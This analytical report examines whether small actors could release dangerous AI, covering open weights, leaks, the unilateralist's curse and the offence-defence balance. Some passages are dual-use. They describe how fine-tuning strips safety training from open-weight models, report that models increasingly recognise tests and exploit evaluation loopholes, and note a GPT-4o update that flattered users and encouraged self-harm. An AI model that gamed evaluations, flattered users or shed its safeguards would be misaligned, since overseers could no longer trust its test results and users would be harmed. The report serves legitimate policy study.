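# Could a small group release a dangerous AI system? The spread of AI capability and the controls on it

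## What the worry is and the terms it needs

A few large companies train and test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide who may use them. One worry in AI policy is that this arrangement is temporary, and that the same abilities will, after a delay, reach anyone with a computer. A handful of people, two teenagers in the usual example, could then release a dangerous system that nobody has tested.

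The worry is that frontier capability reaches small actors after a lag, that some of it is dangerous in their hands, and that nothing reliably stops them from using or releasing it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A small actor is an individual or a few people without the money, staff or testing of a large developer. The lag is the time from when a capability first appears in a frontier model to when it appears in a model anyone can obtain.

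The worry holds only if all three claims are true, and any one of them could be false while the other two are true. A capability might spread quickly but do little damage, because the hard part of an attack is getting the materials or laboratory skill that software does not supply. It might be very dangerous but stay inside a few companies. Or it might be dangerous and widespread, but the firms that rent out computing power or sell laboratory supplies might still catch most of the people who would abuse it.

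The strongest version of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a crude way of building AGI that needs only simple code and an enormous amount of computation. If computing keeps getting cheaper for a few more decades, anyone could eventually "blunder into" building it. The essay notes that almost nobody expects AGI to take that long, and that powerful AI built earlier might change the price of computing or much else in the meantime. The argument assumes that nothing intervenes, so it is a weak guide to the next few years.

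Critics have mostly disputed the claim about danger. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected the gap between freely downloadable models and the best commercial ones to narrow. But they had reviewed the evidence with other researchers and found very little to suggest that downloadable language models helped bad actors more than commercial models or non-AI tools did. They judged image generators differently, since people were already using offshoots of the downloadable generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The review covers models of the GPT-4 generation, so its conclusion about language models needs fresh evidence.

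Narayanan and Kapoor's method has held up better. They asked about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models, the internet and other tools. A related term, uplift, means how much better people do a task with AI help than with the tools they had before. A known weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

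### Weights, training and release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it.

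AI models are trained in stages that differ greatly in cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, describes a first stage that lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most AI laws that set a size limit measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Fine-tuning is later training that changes an existing model at a small fraction of its original cost, for instance to make it better at drafting contracts. The difference in cost matters here because a person who obtains the weights gets the result of the expensive stage for nothing and pays only for the changes.

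A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's or a partner's servers, where the company can monitor use and cut it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The press often calls such models "open source", but most developers keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but not rebuild it. Open-weight models also differ greatly from one another. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looked at the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing such models, and found some about 400 times larger than others. Some arrangements fall between open and closed. Under vetted access, for example, a developer gives a model's riskier abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

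Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. They place others around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers, or staff and software that look for abusive accounts. The safeguards around a model stop working once its weights are published, because a person who runs it on their own machine can leave the filters off. Trained-in safeguards remain in the published weights, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the research as showing that safety training is shallow and that anyone who holds the weights can undo it cheaply.

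A capability the model never acquired is harder to restore. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ranks removing hazardous material from training data among the most durable defences now available, though not a complete one. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights, jointly produced the framework.

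Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere.

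### Four routes to a release

Releasing a system can mean publishing it for others to use or setting it to work on the open internet. A small actor could do this by training a model from scratch, modifying an open-weight model, building an autonomous agent on someone else's model, or spreading leaked or stolen weights.

**Training from nothing** is far beyond any individual if the aim is a frontier model. It takes a huge amount of money for chips and electricity, and a team of specialists experienced in very large training runs. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that only the United States and China seem able to train such models at present. The barrier is slowly getting lower because developers have learned to spread training across several sites, so they depend less on one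 giant data centre. It may already be gone for narrower systems. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described image generators as extremely cheap to train and run.

**Altering an open-weight model** costs little by comparison, and the skill it takes depends on the size of the model and the depth of the change. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who run models without changing the weights;
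- skilled developers, who work with one server and public tools;
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build software around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money and computing power compare with a developer's own.

Tse and colleagues see the risk from the largest open-weight models as concentrated in well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much hardware and expertise. This is a real objection to the picture of two teenagers with a laptop, but it is weakened because one group can supply another. Once a capable team publishes an altered model, ordinary users can download it without having the team's skill. They still need a machine that can run it, so the need for hardware is a stronger barrier than the need for expertise. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically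 to disable their safeguards.

A variant of this route also uses closed models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues note that this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights stay private. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs an existing stronger model to imitate.

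**Building an agent on someone else's model** needs the least money. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it plan, remember, browse the web, run programs and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The builder pays to use the model, or runs a downloaded one, and needs ordinary programming skill. The danger depends heavily on what the builder connects the agent to. An agent confined to a sealed test environment can do much less harm than one with a bank login and unrestricted internet access. The developer of a closed model may notice what is going on and end the account, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see how a downloaded copy is used.

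**Spreading leaked or stolen weights** is much easier than obtaining them. Taking a frontier model's weights from a well-defended company requires an expert intruder or a disloyal employee. Passing them on takes little more than the ability to share a large file, although recipients again need hardware to run the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also found that security varies widely between companies and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A theft would matter more than its likelihood suggests because it would put the best model in existence into circulation at once, without the lag that Bengio and colleagues otherwise put at under a year. The developer might never have prepared that model for open release.

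### Malice, carelessness and the meaning of "untested"

Accounts of this worry describe both a malicious user, who deliberately uses a model to do harm, and a careless releaser, who causes harm by failing to check what the system does. The careless releaser has some other aim, perhaps to launch a product, run an experiment or get attention. Tse and colleagues treat the two cases separately, as misuse and accident.

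Accidents can happen even when no one does anything that looks reckless. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues warn that the person who did the fine-tuning may never find out, because standard tests often miss the change. When many applications are built on one open-weight model, they all inherit its weaknesses, and a fix reaches only those whose developers choose to install it.

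The distinction between carelessness and malice affects which evidence is relevant and which remedies work. An experiment that measures how much AI helps a would-be attacker does not measure how often well-meaning people release faulty systems. A warning label, a safer default setting or the prospect of a lawsuit may change what a careless person does, but will have much less effect on someone who already intends a crime. A single case can also involve both, as when a hobbyist publishes an altered model for amusement and a stranger uses it for fraud.

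As for "untested", the word makes sense only against what large developers do before a launch. Practice differs from company to company, but the usual elements are these:

- working out who might misuse the model, and by what steps (threat modelling);
- measuring whether it has dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons;
- asking specialists to attack it and look for failures (red-teaming), including attempts to get past the safeguards;
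- comparing the results with limits that the company has set in advance;
- bringing in outside auditors, in some cases;
- releasing first to a small group, and publishing an account of the tests.

An open-weight release needs further precautions, because the developer has to consider what other people could turn the model into. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning versions of them for harmful purposes, and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Tse and colleagues describe a staged approach at Z.AI, which first let vetted security partners examine the GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own servers, and held back the weights until the safety evaluations were complete. Both accounts come from the companies concerned.

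Tests apply to a particular version of a system. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change in the system's training data, its tools or how it is released. By that standard, a small actor releases an untested system if they fine-tune a thoroughly tested model and post the result, or if they give the unchanged model new tools and the freedom to act.

Large developers do not always meet the standard either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Test results have also become less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

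## Why more actors make one bad release more likely

The chance that somebody releases a dangerous AI system rises with the number of people who are able to, even if almost all of them decide against it, because it takes only one person to release it. This argument is older than today's AI models. One version concerns people who want to do harm, and another concerns people who mean well but misjudge what they are releasing.

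### Destruction that needs only knowledge

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) compared nuclear weapons with the newer technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon required raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments kept secret. Biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large-scale work too. Joy expected the newer technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause accidents with them or deliberately abuse them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted from an extract on a University of Washington course page).

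Joy's account fits model weights fairly well, since anyone who gets them can use the model without paying to train it. It fits biology less well, because an attacker who has read everything still has to obtain materials and make a difficult procedure work. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough, so his argument doesn't show how much an attacker gains when only knowledge becomes easier to get.

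### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention.

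Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist who discovered this could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the banned students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, the authorities would have been confiscating glass and batteries. The world avoided this because nuclear weapons happened to be hard to make, not because of anyone's foresight.

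The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has these features:

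- states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In the easy-nukes type of vulnerability, the danger comes from people who are both able to cause destruction and part of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive.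 If the same team could, in the same time, produce a pathogen capable of killing billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Judging the risk from an AI model therefore requires estimating the worst that one person could do with it, as well as how many people can run it.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes. The thought experiment shows that such a technology is conceivable and that secrecy would be a poor defence against it. It cannot settle that disagreement, and whether AI is such a technology depends on evidence about AI.

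Bostrom also allows for devastation that nobody intends. In 1954 a well-funded team of American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. When many teams decide separately whether to go ahead with something, the chance that at least one of them makes a serious mistake rises with the number of teams, even if each team is equally careful.

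### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, whatever the others think. Everyone in their model wants what is best for the world, but the group still takes harmful steps too often. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse.

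Suppose that several developers each hold the weights of the same model and could publish them. Publishing would do the world more harm than good, but none of the developers knows this. Each estimates the net value of publishing, with a random error that is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

Let p be the chance that any one developer wrongly judges the harmful release to be good. That developer holds back with probability 1 − p. If there are N developers and they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one publishes is whatever remains:

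P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is 2%, the probability of at least one bad release is about 10% with five developers and about 87% with a hundred, even though each developer is equally careful in both groups. The probability passes 50% at 35 developers.

| Chance that one actor misjudges the release | 5 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
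| 16% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The value of p depends on how harmful the release is compared with the usual size of people's errors. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and with four actors the chance of a release is about one half. If the harm is about twice as large, p falls to about 2%, but a release is still likely when a hundred people can each decide alone.

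When any one developer can release a system, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released. The larger the group, the further the most optimistic estimate tends to lie above the truth. Large groups often estimate well because individual errors cancel out in the average, but the average has no influence on this decision. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A few overcautious developers cannot prevent a beneficial release, because someone else can still go ahead.

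One of the paper's historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting some hunting and little harm, and the rabbits multiplied until they had destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody could undo the introduction, just as nobody can undo a release of model weights. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also applies to reversible steps, but more mildly, because people can undo the mistake with some effort or expense.

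In this argument, N is the number of people who decide for themselves whether to release something. Someone who only downloads a published model doesn't count toward N. Downloads do increase the number of people who could misuse the model and the number who could publish their own altered version.

### When actors share a judgement or defer to others

The formula assumes that people judge independently, and they rarely do. If a hundred developers all followed the result of one safety evaluation, they would in effect make a single decision, and the chance of a release would stay at 2% regardless of their number. If they formed ten groups of ten, each sharing one judgement, the chance would be about 18%. Real developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so the true figure for a hundred of them is probably well below 87%, though nobody has measured how far below.

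In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that real agents' information is not independent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a newer mathematical model of open-weight AI release, has the same difficulty, because it excludes shocks that hit every actor at once and assumes that actors do not learn from one another. A leak of frontier weights would be such a shock, since it would give many people the same ability on the same day.

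Shared judgement also has a drawback, because everyone who relies on a common test will miss any fault that the test misses. If a hundred developers each have a 2% chance of making the mistake, an average of two will make it whether or not their judgements are linked. Linking them means the mistakes happen on fewer occasions, but more developers make them each time. This is still a gain for published weights, because the first copy causes most of the harm and further copies of the same model add little.

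The result also fails if people's errors have a limit. Bostrom and colleagues note that if the harm from a release exceeds the largest error anyone would make in judging it, no well-meaning person will go ahead, however large the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that people understand the danger of sharing weapons technology well enough that altruists rarely share it. This argument is persuasive for something like a bomb design but less so for AI models, because informed people still disagree about which releases are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, saw little evidence of added risk from language models that others wanted to keep closed.

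Actors can also reduce the risk by giving weight to what others would decide. Someone about to publish can ask what it would mean if everyone else in the same position had chosen not to. This should make them more cautious, and the larger the group, the more cautious they should be. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if their estimate of the action's value exceeds zero by about half a standard deviation of the errors in such estimates, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds zero by a full standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people can seldom do these calculations, and they suggest simpler rules, such as following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote.

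A vote would greatly reduce the risk if people took part in it. With five independent developers and a p of 2%, the chance of a harmful release is about 10% without a vote. If a majority had to approve the release, at least three developers would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American researchers suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Those researchers belonged to one profession and could find one another. People who alter AI models at home may not know who else is considering the same release. They could still imagine how a vote would go, but this helps only if the overconfident ones do so, and anyone who wants to cause harm will ignore the result.

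In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) thought that institutions already handle many cases of the curse. A researcher can safely send an overrated drug candidate to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch its dangers. Armstrong expected the curse to matter where those protections are missing: with rare but extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies. He said future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three. He also thought small companies had less reason to worry about the curse than giant ones, because regulators can more easily step in after a small company has launched something harmful. This reasoning does not apply to open weights, because regulators cannot recall them after release.

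The strongest argument against deference comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. The LessWrong post adds the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and argues that the pressure to conform is already strong enough. However, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive obedience. If so, it would do more harm in fields where that obedience has faded.

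In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues also raise the worry that a habit of conformity can help groups that are already powerful. This applies directly to AI, because if only those able to release a frontier model had a vote, the voters would be a few large companies, some of which earn money by keeping their models closed. Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening the vote to everyone the decision affects, but leave the question open.

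### When ability and motive meet

The curse explains how well-meaning people come to release something harmful. The risk from deliberate attackers depends on how many people both want to kill on a large scale and are able to do it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this the centre of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He takes up Joy's warning but rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology. He argues that the same person has seldom had both the ability and the motive to cause such destruction, and that AI could change this.

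Amodei writes that a person who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained molecular biologist with a stable character, a promising career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill many strangers usually lacks that person's discipline and skill. Exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded capture for nearly twenty years, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A capable AI model could make such cases more common by guiding an unskilled person through a difficult process over weeks or months.

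Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million has the motive, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. In a world of eight billion people, the expected number with both would be less than one. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, the expected number would be 800. Amodei thinks that skill currently makes the motive less likely. If he is right, removing the need for skill would have an even larger effect.

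Studies suggesting that many terrorists are relatively well educated seem to count against Amodei's claim that skilled people rarely want to attack anyone. He answers that if only skilled people can carry out a major attack, the attackers who succeed will be skilled even if his claim is true. The answer is logically sound, but it makes his claim harder to test, since a record of successful attackers doesn't show how many unskilled people would have tried.

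A more basic objection is that would-be attackers need more than knowledge. They also need patience, money, materials, a way to avoid notice and a method that works. How much AI adds therefore depends on how often knowledge is what they lack. If half of all motivated attackers already know enough, perfect advice could at most double the number who succeed, other things being equal. If only one in a hundred does, it could multiply that number by a hundred. Amodei's own example is Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to produce anthrax and Ebola with the help of a member trained in virology. He says it failed because it lacked both expertise and resources, so the example does not show which case is closer to the truth. A chatbot can supply expertise much more easily than resources. The trials of novices covered later in this report measure part of the difference AI makes.

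Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want to carry out a biological attack. It might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, it does not match the military fantasies of many violent people, and it could take months of patient work. Murderers also tend to copy one another, so a method can be available for years without becoming popular. He thinks this offers little protection, because motives change and some ideological groups are very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one when the chances are added up across millions of people and several years.

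That reply depends on the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. A tiny chance per person can add up to a large one across many people, but the total depends on the chance per person, which nobody knows. If a million people are able to carry out an attack, a one-in-a-million chance that each does so gives a 63% probability of at least one attack, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives 0.1%. Amodei's essay gives reasons to take the higher figure seriously, but no evidence that could rule out the lower one. He also runs Anthropic, which sells closed models and produced the measurements he cites of how much AI helps with biological weapons.

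### Policing, global governance and their dangers

Bostrom rejects halting all invention to protect a vulnerable world, which he considers unrealistic and ruinous, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Making people less violent would help surprisingly little. Nobody can say in advance whether a new technology would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of potential attackers is a small change compared with that uncertainty, and Bostrom guesses that it would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

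Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing would give general protection against destruction that individuals can cause. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world economic output. He thinks some vulnerabilities would also require much stronger global governance, partly because an attack could come from any one country that refused to police its own people.

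Many people would think this solution worse than the problem. Bostrom accepts much of their argument and does not say whether the world should, on balance, move in this direction. Total surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would expose the ideology's errors. Hanson also warns against relying too heavily on governance. The unilateralist's curse is another reason for caution about a single authority. Reducing the number of people who can make a dangerous decision lowers the chance that someone errs, but if the one remaining decision-maker errs, nobody else can act differently.

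Bostrom says that his argument for these powers is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not give that probability. But he argues against waiting to find out, because a discovery could be used as a weapon within hours or days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore raises the possibility of building one early and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that a later government would then inherit a finished system for controlling people.

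AI would be especially hard to police in this way, because a person who alters a model to do harm uses the same kind of computer and much the same software as someone who alters it for a harmless purpose. To tell them apart, the authorities would have to see what people type and what appears on their screens, which would require surveillance as intrusive as the Panopticon.

Bostrom also lists narrower measures against biological attacks, which would restrict freedom far less. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do the most dangerous work. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own the machines. These measures give only partial protection, and they depend on the attacker having to use a monitored laboratory or supplier.

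## Whether wide access favours attackers, defenders or neither

Wide access gives AI models to defenders as well as attackers. Software companies can use them to find weaknesses in their own products, and public health agencies can use them to look for signs of an outbreak. The danger added by wide access therefore depends on which side gains more from the models and which side gets them first.

### The dispute at OpenAI's founding

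When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in 2015, they planned to make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not, and he expected many AI systems to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor gained control of it.

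In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander answered that they should have worried about a careless developer rather than a malicious person. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start level. Dr. Good can win only with a large lead, which he would lose by publishing his work. Altman's argument about malice and Alexander's about carelessness therefore need separate answers.

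Alexander thought the right policy depended on how suddenly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If it improves gradually and people can control it, many similar systems will coexist, and sharing them stops any one owner from gaining too much power. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond human ability within weeks. Sharing would then achieve little, because the first system to pull ahead would do so before the others could restrain it.

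Alexander has since dropped his assumption that anyone with a copy of the algorithms behind an advanced AI could become a frontier developer. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he explains that critics of OpenAI's plan had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so a person who downloads a model today can use it but cannot push it past the frontier. Dr. Amoral can still do damage with a downloaded model, but he is much less likely to win the race with one.

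### Why large developers meet new dangers first

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93% accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips had been doubling about every two years, and better methods halved the amount of computing needed about every nine months.

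In their model, a developer spends an amount of money i on training. The function h gives the number of calculations that this money buys, and the function a gives the performance p that those calculations produce:

p = a(h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same spending also buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody had before, which they call the performance effect.

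Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model's performance passes a certain threshold. A large developer crosses the threshold first, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the large developer has a much stronger model, which it may be able to use for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them with a weaker model.

At the rates given above, the cost of training falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $28 million after one year, $620,000 after four and $1,000 after nine. These rates come from AI chips and image recognition, so they illustrate the effect and do not forecast the cost of training a frontier language model.

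The leaders' advantage can be larger or smaller than this. It grows when they increase their spending. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4. The advantage shrinks when a developer publishes a model's weights, when someone steals them, or when further progress stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later developers could easily catch up. If a public model is already good enough to help with some attack, a better private one may add little for attackers or defenders.

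Pilz and colleagues also note that the leaders may fail to notice a dangerous ability before they release it. Some specialised models need little computing from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to discover what a model of that kind can do.

### The adaptation buffer

The leaders' advantage gives everyone else some time to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a capability appears in frontier models, or when developers can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability becomes widely available.

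Toner doubts that governments can permanently stop a capability from spreading, so she wants them to use this time to prepare. Governments can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with the largest data centres, but keeping one particular ability away from terrorists is harder, because that ability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and the authorities had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

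Suppose that a capability reaches the public four months after it first appears, and that the defence against it takes twelve months to put in place. If work on the defence starts when the capability appears, people are exposed for eight months. More generally:

exposure = time the defence takes − lag − advance warning

If the result is negative, the defence is ready in time. Toner suggests forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and briefly delaying their open release. In the example, five months of advance warning would cut the exposure to three months, and a three-month delay in release would remove the rest. The same two measures help slower defences proportionally less. If a defence takes three years, they reduce the exposure from 32 months to 24.

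This calculation assumes that someone starts work at once and that dangers arrive one at a time. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each left people exposed for eight months, they would always be exposed to at least one. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast. It could also fail if someone finds a technique that makes models the public already has much better at hacking, since there would be almost no buffer. She does not apply her argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control.

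The defences she suggests include training the operators of power grids and other vital systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged such work to complement limits on AI systems themselves.

### How the balance changes with scale

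Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to it when both sides invest more. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because an attacker can go round it. If the defender spends twice as much and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as useful. Similarly, in their models of ground invasions and some cyberattacks, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

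Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When attackers and defenders both search badly for flaws, they find different ones, so a better search tool gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once both search very well, the defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker finds. If AI makes searching much more thorough, defenders could therefore end up safer than before, but only after a dangerous period. Even then they would not be completely safe, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If both sides find 99% of flaws, there is still a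 63% chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed.

The example also gives both sides equally good tools, and restrictions on access can upset that equality. The developer who blogs as antirez argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss flaws they could otherwise find if they are left out of the programmes that offer the best models. Meanwhile, well-resourced attackers can train open-weight models to find such flaws. Vetted access would answer this objection only if it reached small projects as well as large companies.

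In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that anyone has long been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the change to AI.

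### Patches and pathogens

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, partly because software is unusually easy to repair. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publication gives them less new information than it seems to.

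Few other fields have all these advantages. Scientists have tried for decades to make an HIV vaccine, so publishing how a dangerous virus works may help an attacker without leading to a cure. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the habits of computer security without checking that they fit AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports their tentative conclusion that publication will probably favour attackers more as AI models grow more capable.

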